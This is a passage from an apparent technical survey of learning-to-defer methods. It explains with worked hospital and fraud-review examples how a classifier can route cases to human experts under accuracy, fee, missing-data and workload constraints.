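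Real annotators also appear to share errors. Keswani and colleagues had crowdworkers label Twitter posts, with about ten people per post. The average person was right on 77% of posts, and the majority vote was right on about 87%. If ten people with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on about 96%. Some of the shortfall may come from posts whose reference label is doubtful.

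To find shared errors, the hospital has to check how often its doctors are wrong on the same films, because separate estimates of each doctor's accuracy do not show this overlap.

### A committee with learned weights

Keswani and colleagues train the model together with a second network that forms a committee for each case. From x alone, this network gives every expert, and the model itself, a weight between 0 and 1. Each expert puts her whole weight behind her answer, while the model divides its weight among the labels in proportion to its probabilities. If W_k is the total weight behind label k, the system gives that label the probability

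exp(W_k) / Σ_i exp(W_i)

and answers with the label that has the largest total. With only two labels, they use a variant that chooses the first label if the weight behind it is above 0.5, which is a true majority only when all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the model has a weight of 0.4 and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.5, normal 0.3 and fluid 0.2. Expert A, with a weight of 0.5, says pneumonia, and expert B, with a weight of 0.6, says fluid. The totals are 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.68 for fluid and 0.12 for normal, so the committee answers pneumonia, although B has more weight than A.

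The training loss has two parts:

L = a · (loss of the model alone) + b · (−log of the committee's probability for the correct label)

If the film shows pneumonia, the second part raises A's weight by 0.61 and lowers B's by 0.39, for a step of size 1. The model's weight rises by 0.16, because the model rated pneumonia as probable but not certain.

The second part also trains the model, whose probabilities contribute to the totals. As in other joint training, the model can then specialise in the cases that the experts don't take, so *a* can in principle be zero. But an untrained model answers almost at random, so it gets a low weight, which slows its training. To give it a head start, Keswani and colleagues suggest setting *a* to 1 and letting *b* rise from 0 towards 1. If *b* rises too slowly, the model may not specialise.

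The first test of the method used 1,000 artificial points in three clusters of about equal size. A straight line separates the two labels in the first cluster. In the other two, the model can't predict the labels better than chance, but one expert is always right in the second cluster and another in the third. Each expert guesses outside her own cluster. A linear model trained on all the points was right on about 67% of them, and the learned committee was right on 100%. Two methods from research on crowdwork, which treated an already trained model as one more worker, reached 67% and about 83%.

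Consulting every member with some weight would be expensive, so Keswani and colleagues also tried drawing a few members at random, in proportion to their weights. With a single draw, accuracy on the artificial points fell to 91%, because one expert had some weight on points that the model could classify. Always choosing the member with the largest weight might have avoided many of the mistakes, so the drop does not show that those points needed several opinions.

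The training loss can also include a penalty on each expert's weight, which shifts work towards the model. Keswani and colleagues randomly hide each expert's answers during training to keep one person from getting most of the weight.

### Experts biased against a group

An expert may be accurate on average but less accurate for one group of people. A committee trained only for overall accuracy can give that expert a large weight and make the system treat that group worse. Keswani and colleagues propose two loss functions to address this. The *balanced* loss counts every group equally, whatever its size, and the *minimax* loss reduces the highest group loss. They prove that, with two groups, the gap in loss between the groups is no larger under the best minimax solution than under the best ordinary one. The system needs to know people's groups only during training.

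They tested both remedies on the task of recognising offensive posts, using about 25,000 Twitter posts, of which software had classified 36% as African-American English (AAE). Each team had 20 synthetic experts, of whom 15 were less accurate on AAE posts and five were less accurate on the others. Each expert's accuracy on the kind of post she judged better was a random number between 60% and 100%, and her accuracy on the other kind was between 60% and that number. The results are averages over 100 teams.

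| Who decides | All posts | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Five experts chosen at random | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Fixed committee of the most accurate members | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Learned committee, ordinary loss | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Learned committee, balanced loss | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Learned committee, minimax loss | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Minimax loss, five random draws | 98% | 98% | 97% |

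The minimax loss gave the best overall accuracy, although only the ordinary loss is designed for overall performance. This suggests that ordinary training produced a committee well short of the best one. A fixed committee, chosen without regard to the content of the post, also beat the ordinary and balanced versions. Keswani and colleagues object that a fixed committee gives all the work to the same few people.

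The learned committees saved little human work. The model had only about 5% of the weight on average, so with five draws it was included in about a quarter of the decisions. People filled all five places on the other posts. The synthetic experts also made independent errors, which is the most favourable condition for a vote.

### Sets that contain the best expert

Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how many experts to consult. They intend the method for cases where asking more experts adds little effort or expense, such as when a system can message several people at once. If every expert charges a fee, they think it makes sense to ask only one.

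The goal is to select a set of experts that includes, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the one most likely to be right. Past cases show which experts were right but not which one was most likely to be right, so the method calibrates on the experts who answered correctly.

The naive version ranks the experts by estimated accuracy. For each past case, it adds up the estimates, starting with the highest, until it has included every expert who was right. The total is that case's score. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and only the first two experts were right, the score is 1.7. If the fourth was also right by luck, the score is 2.5. The method then sets a limit so that about 90% of past cases score at or below it. For a new case, it adds experts in order until their total reaches the limit. Lucky guesses by weak experts raise the limit and make the sets of experts too large.

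The regularised version includes expert j, whose estimated accuracy is s_j, if

s_j + β(s_j − κ) > 1 − λ

This is equivalent to a single cut-off on the estimate, (1 − λ + βκ)/(1 + β). With β = 1, κ = 0.6 and λ = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.65, so the set contains the first two experts. The method chooses κ and β using a separate part of the deferred cases, then chooses λ so that the sets leave out, on average, at most 10% of the experts who would be right. A lucky guess matters less here because the set no longer has to extend to the lowest-ranked expert who was right.

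A set can contain the best expert and still give the wrong answer. For example, a majority vote among the doctors with accuracies of 95%, 60% and 60% is right only 81.6% of the time. A set of all the experts always contains the best one, so the guarantee is useful only if the sets are small.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic experts. Each expert was always right on some classes. On the rest, it was always wrong in one version of the test and answered at random in the other. The regularised sets were close to the right size in both versions, while the naive sets were too large, especially when the experts answered at random.

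Verma and colleagues then had the experts in each regularised set vote, and compared the result with a vote among the five top-ranked experts. When only one or two experts were reliable, the adaptive sets gave a system accuracy of about 90%, against less than 80% for the fixed five, where at least three unreliable experts could outvote the others. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods did equally well.

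The comparison did not include sending each image to the top-ranked expert alone. Reliable experts in this test never made mistakes, so a second expert could help only if the system had mistaken an unreliable expert for a reliable one. The result supports varying the committee's size, but it does not show that a committee beats one well-chosen expert.

### The k best experts

In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) let the hospital set k, the number of opinions. As before, each decision-maker's cost can include a fee as well as errors, and a group's loss is the sum of its members' costs. The policy minimizes that sum by ranking the experts and the model by expected cost and choosing the k with the lowest.

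The surrogate loss does not contain k, the number of experts consulted, so a hospital can train one policy and later change from one reader to three without retraining it. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent for every k, but this guarantee covers the sum of the costs, not the accuracy of a vote.

Suppose five doctors charge the same fee. Doctors A, B and C are each right on 85% of films but always make the same mistakes. Doctors D and E are each right on 80% and err independently of everyone else. Choosing the three doctors with the lowest fees and individual error rates would select A, B and C, whose majority is right 85% of the time. A majority of A, D and E would be right 91.2% of the time, even though D and E are individually less accurate than B and C.

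In a second version, another network chooses k for each case. Its loss is the error of the group's combined answer plus a penalty for the experts' fees, so the designers have to decide how to combine the answers. With a majority vote, training can take shared errors into account when setting k, but the ranking of the experts still does not account for them.

The number of experts, k, should vary with the difficulty of the case. Suppose extra readings are worthwhile only if they add an average of more than 2 percentage points of accuracy each, or 4 points for two readings. On a film that three independent doctors would each read correctly 80% of the time, using their majority vote instead of one doctor's reading adds 9.6 points, so the two extra readings are worthwhile. On an easier film, where each doctor is right 97% of the time, they add only 2.7 points, so one doctor is enough.

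Montreuil and colleagues tested the policy on predicting house prices in California, with six trained predictors, including the main model. Measured by the best prediction among those consulted, the error was 6.23 when the system chose k for each house and consulted 4.77 predictors on average, and 6.21 when it consulted all six. This measure has limited practical use because nobody can identify the best prediction without knowing the price. On a measure that averaged over the chosen predictors, consulting more of them could increase the error, which was 8.53 with a variable k and 10.08 with a fixed k.

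*One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) extends the approach to training the model and the policy together. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a variable k gave higher accuracy at a lower consultation cost than a single expert or a fixed k.

### More information for one expert

A hospital could give the first reader more information, such as an earlier X-ray, instead of paying for a second reader. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a policy to choose both the expert and the information. The policy makes both choices before receiving the information, and the expert and the information each carry a fee.

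Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of a certain kind of film, or 90% if she also sees the patient's earlier X-ray. The lung physician is right on 86% without the earlier X-ray and 87% with it. Retrieving it counts as 0.02 of an error. If both experts charge the same fee, the radiologist's lowest expected loss is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, with the earlier X-ray, and the lung physician's is 0.14, without it. The radiologist should therefore get the case together with the earlier X-ray, although she would be the wrong choice without it.

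Montreuil and colleagues prove that the obvious way to train such a policy, multiplying one loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information, is inconsistent. In one of their examples, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first expert without extra information is the best choice, but the product loss selects the second expert because the 0.90 affects the comparison, even though nobody would use that option.

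Their own method picks one expert as a reference and estimates how often she is wrong without extra information. For every other combination of expert and information, it estimates two chances of error, one for cases the reference expert gets right and one for cases she gets wrong. If those chances are 0.1 and 0.6 and the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the combination is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of cases. Each past case helps train the reference estimate, even if nobody obtained extra information on it.

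The researchers tested the method on checking factual claims and detecting card fraud. All the experts were trained models, and the extra information was retrieved text in the first task and additional transaction details in the second. At one typical fee level, the average error plus fees was 0.576 for claims and 0.253 for fraud with the new method, compared with 0.627 and 0.273 for a policy that could choose only the expert. A simpler method that scored every combination directly came much closer to the new method, at 0.584 and 0.258. The researchers used the evaluation data to choose among versions of each trained policy, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

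Spreading the information budget across more training cases also helped. With a budget of 8,000 requests in the fraud task, requesting one item for each of 8,000 transactions gave a loss of 0.256, while requesting all four items for each of 2,000 transactions gave 0.263.

### Expert hours and disagreement

If a hospital defers 300 films, sending each to three doctors takes 900 readings instead of 300. The hospital needs fewer readings if it asks the third doctor only when the first two disagree. With two possible findings and independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of films. The hospital then averages 2.32 readings per film and gets 89.6% of films right, the same as if all three doctors voted on every film.

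The hospital could also use those hours to have doctors read films that the model would otherwise handle alone. Compared with one doctor, the 1.32 extra readings add 9.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about 7.3 points per reading. If the model is right on 72% of another group of films and a doctor is right on 80%, a first reading by a doctor adds 8 points, which is a better use of the doctor's time.

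The model's answer can also count as one of the three votes, although an ordinary deferral policy discards it once a film goes to a doctor. If the model is right on 80% of the deferred films and its errors are independent of the doctors', the hospital can ask one doctor about each film and a second only when the first disagrees with the model. This also gives 89.6% accuracy, but takes an average of only 1.32 readings per film.

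When there are more than two possible findings, all three doctors may give different answers. With four possible findings and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, this happens on about 6.6% of films. The hospital then needs another rule, such as following the doctor with the highest estimated accuracy on that film. If it sends the film to one more doctor, she should not see the earlier answers, because a doctor who tends to agree with a senior colleague would not give an independent opinion.

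## How can experts be judged from few labels, or when they change?

In their standard form, the softmax and OvA losses need every expert's answer on every training case, which few records contain. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) describes two research collections that lack complete answers, even though researchers built both to have several opinions per image. In a set of 4,374 chest X-rays from the NIH, three of 22 radiologists first read each film, and the busiest read only 2,350. In MiceBone, a set of 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone, 79 people supplied labels but only eight labelled every image. A hospital or moderation team usually has one or two opinions per case, and a fraud-review system by Alves and colleagues trains on a single analyst's opinion per case.

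Small differences between experts take many answers to detect. A hospital needs about 900 graded films from each of two doctors to tell one who is right on 80% of films from one who is right on 85%. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when the two are equally good. If both doctors read the same films and tend to miss the same ones, fewer than 500 may be enough. Telling a doctor who is right on 70% of films from one who is right on 90% takes about 60 films from each. A policy that routes films by kind needs this many for each kind.

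Gaps in the record can also distort training. The softmax loss has no term for an expert who was wrong, so it treats an expert who never read a film the same as one who misread it. A doctor who read a third of the films and was right on 90% of those would get an estimated accuracy of 30%. With the OvA loss, the hospital can drop both of an expert's terms on films she did not read. Her estimated accuracy is then based only on the films she read, which may differ from the ones the policy would send her.

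### When past assignment distorts the record

Hospitals tend to give difficult films to their best readers. Here are the records of two invented doctors who have each read 1,000 films.

| | Easy films | Hard films | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | 95% of 200 | 75% of 800 | 79% |
| Junior doctor | 90% of 900 | 60% of 100 | 87% |

The senior doctor is better on both kinds of film, but her record is 8 points worse because 80% of her films were hard. If each doctor had read all 2,000 films, the senior would have been right on 86% and the junior on 76.5%. A policy that relied on the raw records would defer a typical film for which the model's confidence is 0.82 to the junior doctor, who is less accurate than the model, instead of the senior doctor, who is more accurate than both.

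If x shows which films are hard, the hospital can compare the doctors on each kind separately, and a policy trained on x can learn the difference. This works only if both doctors have read enough films of each kind. If the junior had read just 20 hard films and got 12 right, the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy on them would run from about 39% to 78%. If she had read none, any estimate of that accuracy would depend on assuming that she resembles other doctors or that her skill carries over from easy films.

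Adjustment fails if difficulty influenced the assignment but is missing from x. A triage nurse may have sent the sickest-looking patients' films to the senior doctor without writing down why. The policy then cannot detect the difference in difficulty between the two doctors' films, and its estimates settle at 79% and 87% however many records it has. To avoid this, the hospital can assign some films at random. Randomly assigning 9% of 20,000 films a year would give each of two doctors 900 films that are comparable in both recorded and unrecorded respects. The usual reader can check those films afterwards.

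Correct labels can be missing for a similar reason. If patients get a CT scan only when the reader suspects a collapsed lung, the scans confirm the cases she caught but seldom reveal the ones she missed. Dervovic and Cashmore, in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, warn that ignoring unlabelled cases can bias the measured performance of a classifier, especially when the labels are not missing at random. They fill in the missing labels many times and report the range of results. They studied classifiers, but a doctor's measured performance can be biased in the same way.

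### Estimating the answers nobody gave

Nguyen and colleagues train a policy on incomplete records by treating both the experts' missing answers and the choice of who should decide each film as unknowns. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating the unknowns and training on the estimates. The policy gives each decision-maker a share of the responsibility for each film, and a separate network for each expert predicts that expert's answers.

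In the first step, the method uses the correct label to update the shares. Roughly, it multiplies each share by the probability that the decision-maker gives the right answer, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Take a film that shows pneumonia, with shares of 0.5 for the model, 0.3 for expert A and 0.2 for expert B. The model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.4. A said pneumonia, which counts as a probability of 1. B never read the film, but her network gives a probability of 0.6 that she would have said pneumonia. The products are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.12, so the new shares are 32% for the model, 48% for A and 19% for B. The method also estimates B's missing answer by moving her network's prediction towards the correct label, and it moves the prediction further if her share is large.

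Next, the method applies any workload limits. If the hospital wants each expert to take between 20% and 30% of cases, the method changes the shares as little as possible to bring their averages into that range. Finally, it trains the policy to predict the shares from the film, each expert's network on her real and estimated answers, and the model on the correct labels. It then starts again with the new networks.

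Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random from several datasets and compared their method with two alternatives. One chooses only among the experts who answered each training case. The other, by Hemmer and colleagues, trains a classifier to imitate each expert, uses its predictions to fill in that expert's missing answers, and then trains an ordinary deferral policy on the completed data. The figures are system accuracy averaged over every level of coverage, from the experts deciding every case to the model deciding every case.

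| Images and experts | Answers missing | Only those who answered | Fill in first (better of two versions) | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two synthetic experts | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang colon tissue, two pathologists | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
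| | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| NIH chest X-rays, one radiologist | 20% | 91.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |

The new method beat the better alternative by 0.5 to 3.5 points in every setting. Recovering missing answers cannot fully explain this lead, because the new method scored higher with 30% of the answers missing than it did with none missing. With complete answers, all the methods reduce to the same one, which scored 89.5 on Chaoyang and 79.6 on MiceBone. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these lower scores to annotators whose accuracy changed between the training and test images. On MiceBone, ordinary training with complete answers favoured the annotator with the best training record, 86.6%, who then scored 84.5% on the test images. Choosing the top scorer of eight annotators makes such a drop more likely.

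Limiting workload in the same situation helped on MiceBone, where dividing the deferred images equally among the annotators gave higher overall accuracy than letting the policy divide them. But on Chaoyang, with all three pathologists available and half their answers missing, equal division lowered system accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. The unrestricted policy had sent 46% of the images to the most accurate pathologist.

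That pathologist's accuracy was 99%, but the correct labels on Chaoyang are the majority vote of the same three pathologists, so her score measures how often she agreed with a majority vote that included her own. The missing answers were also a random sample, so the tests give little evidence about records in which past assignment affected which cases each expert saw. If the junior doctor's few hard films looked like easy ones in x, her network would estimate her accuracy at about 87% on both, and the method would fill in her missing answers accordingly.

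The method also needs a separate network for each expert. With eight annotators, training took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours for the method that uses only the annotators who answered. For teams of hundreds, Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping experts who behave alike and training one network per group.

### Choosing which answers to collect

Suppose a hospital has an archive of films whose correct labels are known, and it can pay doctors to read some of them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for learning which doctor should read which film. The method starts with a large set of possible policies for assigning films to doctors and gradually discards the bad ones. A reading is worth paying for only if it could help distinguish between the remaining policies.

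For each film, the method picks one decision-maker at random, with equal chances. It then computes the surrogate loss that each remaining candidate policy would have for sending the film to that person. The probability of asking that person is the difference between the largest and smallest of these losses. If the losses for the lung physician run from 0.1 to 0.3, the hospital asks her with probability 0.2. If the losses are all the same, the hospital does not ask her.

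The method favours informative films, so the answers it collects are not typical, and it weights them to correct for this. Suppose there are four decision-makers, the model and three doctors. If the method picks the lung physician with probability 1/4 and asks her with probability 0.2, her answer on such a film has weight 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20. On average, the weighted total equals what the hospital would have found by asking everyone about every film. The method can make this correction because it sets the probabilities itself. The same approach would correct the senior and junior doctors' records, but nobody knows the probability with which each film in an old record went to each doctor.

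After each answer, the method drops every candidate whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest by more than a margin that narrows as cases accumulate. DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best candidate survives and the chosen policy's surrogate loss exceeds that candidate's by at most twice the margin. This bound is loose. With four decision-makers and 2,048 candidates, at 95% confidence, it allows an excess loss of 1.7 after 10,000 films, even though the loss only ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.19 after a million.

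They also bound the number of questions. If some candidate has almost no surrogate loss, the number grows at most with the square root of the number of films, ignoring logarithmic factors. 100 times as many films would then need roughly ten times as many answers, compared with 100 times as many if everyone were asked. This result assumes that at least one decision-maker is right on every case. If even the best candidate has a substantial loss, the bound also includes a term proportional to the number of films.

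On ten public datasets, the method matched the accuracy of a policy trained on all the experts' answers. It used about 35–40% of those answers on datasets with two classes and less than 30% on datasets with more. The experts were all synthetic, one for each class, and each was always right on that class and guessed on the rest.

Much of the saving comes from asking at most one expert per case. This rule halves the number of answers when there are two experts, and removes 96% of them in the dataset of handwritten-style letters, which has 26. Choosing informative cases only explains the further drop from 50% to between 35% and 40% in the two-class datasets. The main experiments compared the method only with asking every expert, so they do not show whether asking one random expert per case would have worked as well.

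### Experts the system has never seen

Bary and colleagues can add a new doctor to their table as soon as she has a record, but a policy with one output per expert has no output for her. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a policy on many experts so that it can judge a new one from a small sample of her work. They suggest that a radiologist could provide the sample by diagnosing a few old films before her shift.

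The policy has one deferral score, d(x, ψ), where ψ is a summary of the available expert. To produce ψ, a network converts each film in the sample, with its correct label and the doctor's answer, into a list of numbers and averages the lists. Training uses the softmax loss with a single deferral option, summed over the training experts. Minimizing this loss again gives the optimal rule, which now uses the available expert's accuracy on the given film.

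Averaging gives every sampled answer the same weight, even though a doctor's answers on fracture films reveal little about how she reads lung nodules. A second version of the network therefore gives more weight to sampled films that resemble the current one. A third approach trains an ordinary policy for the average expert, then adjusts it with a few training steps on a new expert's answers. This approach is slower when a new expert arrives. In one test, it took 248 seconds to process 5,000 images, compared with about 15 for the summary network.

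Tailor and colleagues used samples of 50 answers for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 140 for HAM10000. Every expert was synthetic. On CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, each expert was perfect on one class. On any other class, it was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. During testing, five new experts replaced five of the ten training experts, and one randomly chosen expert was available for each image. When p was low, the experts differed sharply, so the policy with a summary was more accurate than a policy for the average expert. The gap narrowed as p rose towards 0.95, because the experts became nearly interchangeable.

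Such specialists are easy to recognise. With p = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, an expert is right on 19% of the images outside her own class, including lucky guesses. If she gets three images of one class right in a row, the chance that it is her specialty rises from 10% to 94%. Real doctors seldom differ this much, and a sample of 50 gives little evidence of whether a newcomer is right 80% or 85% of the time.

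The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for top scorers can partly offset this by moving her score towards the population average. If she reads 45 of 50 films correctly and doctors average 80%, her estimated accuracy is about 82% when the standard deviation among doctors is 3 points, and about 88% when it is 10 points. Both estimates are misleading if she comes from a different population, for example because she trained in another specialty. Tailor and colleagues assume that she does not.

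Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, make the Bayesian summary explicit. Bary and colleagues describe this summary as an interpretable representation of an expert's performance, meant to work for experts unlike those seen before. Unlike the method of Tailor and colleagues, this one needs no expert answers on the training images. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) keeps the training experts but generates most of their answers from a few real ones.

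If a new doctor has supplied no sample, the summary network of Tailor and colleagues hardly ever defers to her, and coverage is nearly 99%. Their view that this is safe holds only if the model is good, because an average doctor would probably do better on films where the model is close to guessing. For that situation they suggest a second policy, trained for the average expert.

Their tests never had two experts available at once, so the policy only had to decide whether to defer. Choosing among several experts should be possible in principle. The class scores do not depend on the expert, so a hospital could compute d(x, ψ) for each doctor on duty and compare the results directly.

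### Experts who come and go

A sample of a doctor's answers shows how accurate she was when she gave them, but she may tire during a shift or improve over a year. The group of doctors on duty also changes by the hour. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate training phase and trains the policy while it is in use. For each case, the policy receives x and a list of the available experts, then either answers or picks one of them. The only feedback is whether that choice was right. If the policy answers "normal" and is wrong, the feedback doesn't include the true finding or what any doctor would have said.

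A policy that always chose the option that seemed best would never detect improvement in a doctor it did not choose. So the system chooses at random with a small probability, and it weights what it learns from each choice by one over the probability of that choice, as DeSalvo and colleagues do. When a doctor is off duty, the loss leaves out her score, so her absence does not count against her.

In the analysed version, the probability of a random choice at case t is t^(−1/3), up to a maximum of 1/2. This is 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000, with about 700 random choices expected in the first 10,000 cases. The random choice is among the possible findings as well as the experts, so with four findings and three doctors on duty, four in seven of these cases would get a random finding. No hospital could allow this for patients, though it may be tolerable for sorting news articles. A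 hospital could instead let a doctor make the actual diagnosis and use the random finding only for learning.

Dang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the policy's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. After T cases, expected regret is at most a constant times T^(2/3). The upper bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving this bound takes eight times as many cases. The constant grows with the number of classes and experts.

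The bound applies to policies with linear scores, and it assumes that one fixed policy of this kind has as low a surrogate loss as choosing the best one separately for every case. The experts can still change, but only in ways that are reflected in x. For example, if a doctor is less accurate after midnight, x has to include the time.

A faster rate, proportional to √T, also holds if one option has a share of at least 1 − 1/√T on every case. The theorem requires T to be 16 or more, so that share must be at least 75%. As with the softmax shares, the classes count for 1 in total and each expert for at most 1, so no expert's share can exceed one half. The dominant option must therefore always be a class, and the best policy would never defer. Dang and colleagues present the condition as a theoretical case and do not claim that their experiments meet it.

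In the main test, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with the help of three synthetic experts. Each expert initially knew two topics and guessed on the others, but their specialties and availability changed during the run. The experts the policy consulted were usually right, its loss stayed stable, and accuracy rose while the specialties were shifting. The theorem does not cover this test, which used a different learning rule and made more choices at random, starting with half of the first 400 articles. On CIFAR-10H, where people supplied the answers, the policy was also more accurate than a baseline that used only confidence.

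## How is the work shared when experts' time is limited?

The optimal rule assigns each case separately, with no limit on how many go to one expert. If one radiologist is better than the model and all her colleagues on every film, the rule sends her every film, which no hospital could do. The hospital has to choose which films she reads, and the right choice depends on who would read the rest.

### Two experts and four cases

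Suppose experts A and B share four cases, and each has time for two. The table gives their chances of being right.

| Case | Expert A | Expert B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A is better on every case, so without a limit the optimal rule would give her all four, for an expected 3.50 correct answers. If she can take only two, it is better to give her cases 2 and 4, where her lead over B is largest, even though case 4 is the one she finds hardest. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 3.40. Giving her cases 1 and 2, the two she is most likely to get right, yields 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 3.15, because it uses her time on case 1, where B is nearly as good.

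Dividing the cases at random would also give 3.15 on average, so assigning cases according to A's strengths gained nothing. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that if each decision-maker has to take a fixed share of the cases, a policy based only on their average accuracies does no better in the long run than random assignment.

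Under the best assignment, A and B are both right on 85% of the cases they receive, so their accuracy doesn't show that A is more skilled. The same problem arose with the senior doctor who read mostly hard films. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly selected cases and evaluating the analyst on those.

### A price for each expert's time

With hundreds of cases and several experts, comparing every possible assignment is impractical. The solution is to put a price on each expert's time, measured in the same units as accuracy, and send each case to the expert with the highest

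α_j(x) − p_j

where p_j is the price of expert j. The model can be one of the options, with c(x) as its accuracy and a price of zero because its time is unlimited.

To see why this works, suppose the penalties lead to an assignment that uses exactly the time each expert has. Every case goes to the option with the highest score, so no other assignment has a higher total score. The total score is the expected number of correct answers minus the total penalty. Any other assignment that gives each expert the same number of cases has the same total penalty, so its expected number of correct answers cannot be higher. Wu and colleagues prove that suitable penalties always exist, although the policy may have to break ties at random when many cases look the same. An expert with time to spare has a penalty of zero.

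In the example, A gets a case if her lead over B is larger than the amount by which her price exceeds B's. She should get cases 2 and 4 but not 1 and 3, so her price has to be between 0.05 and 0.30 higher than B's. For instance, subtracting a difference of 0.10 from A's scores leaves 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and B gets cases 1 and 3. The ends of the range also measure the value of A's time: if she could take a third case from B, the expected number of correct answers would rise by 0.05, and if she had to give one up, it would fall by 0.30. With many cases, the range is usually very narrow.

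Each expert has her own price and gets a case only if she outperforms the model on it by more than that price. The earlier fees for the consultant and the junior doctor worked the same way, but the hospital chose them. The number of cases and the time available determine the prices, so they have to rise on a busy day.

Adding the model can change which cases A should take. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.78 on case 4 and at most 0.70 on the others. A's lead on case 4 is now only 0.02, because the alternative is the model rather than B. A should take case 2 and either case 1 or case 3, B should take whichever of those two is left, and the model should handle case 4. The expected number of correct answers rises to 3.43.

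### Unequal error costs

So far, every mistake has counted the same. If a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the hospital needs two error rates for each expert. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of film have cancer, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

| | Dr C | Dr D |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 5% | 20% |
| False alarms among patients without cancer | 15% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 93.5% |
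| Expected cost per film, in false alarms | 0.235 | 0.445 |

Dr C's expected loss is 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235. She is less accurate than Dr D but does about half as much harm. Dr D would be the better choice only if a miss were less than six times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy alone cannot show this because it counts misses and false alarms equally.

The model's answer also has to account for how serious each error is. On these films, answering "no cancer" is right 90% of the time but has an expected loss of 20 × 0.10 = 2. If the model keeps the film, it should answer "cancer", which is wrong 90% of the time but has an expected loss of only 0.90. When experts' time is limited, the policy adds a penalty for using each expert's time to her expected loss and chooses the option with the lowest total.

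Alves and colleagues weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. The resulting estimate is a weighted accuracy, in which each cancer counts 20 times as much as a healthy patient. This accuracy is 92% for Dr C and 85% for Dr D, which ranks them correctly. But the estimate holds only for the chosen costs, so a hospital that changed them would have to retrain, whereas with separate error rates it would only have to repeat the calculation.

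### DeCCaF

DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, combines these costs with limits on each expert's workload. A classifier estimates the probability of each class, and a second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once.

The second model covers the whole team. It takes a case and an expert's identity and estimates the probability that the expert would decide the case correctly, so each past case needs an opinion from only one expert. A separate model for each of nine analysts would have only about a ninth of the records to learn from. The joint model can learn from all of them, for example, that a certain kind of application confuses most people, and it can still learn how individuals differ.

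The optimiser receives these estimates and the number of cases each expert can take from the batch. It assigns each case to exactly one decision-maker, looking for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions within those limits. Finding the best assignment can take a very long time, so the optimiser stops after a set period and returns the best one it has found. Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement after 60 seconds.

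Only this stage uses the workload limits, so a manager can enter the day's roster without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues instead build their limits into training, as do methods whose loss includes a fixed penalty for each expert.

The published method has a problem in how it combines error weights with workload limits. Weighted accuracy ranks the experts correctly on one case, but the optimiser adds it up over cases with very different amounts at stake. Suppose one film has a 50% chance of showing cancer and another a 1% chance. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the average stake, measured in false alarms, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 = 10.5 on the first film and 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 = 1.19 on the second. If the best doctor can read only one film, and leads by 5 points of weighted accuracy on the first and 30 points on the second, the optimiser would give her the second. That saves the equivalent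 of 0.36 false alarms, while giving her the first would save 0.53. Multiplying each weighted accuracy by the film's average stake would correct this.

### The fraud test

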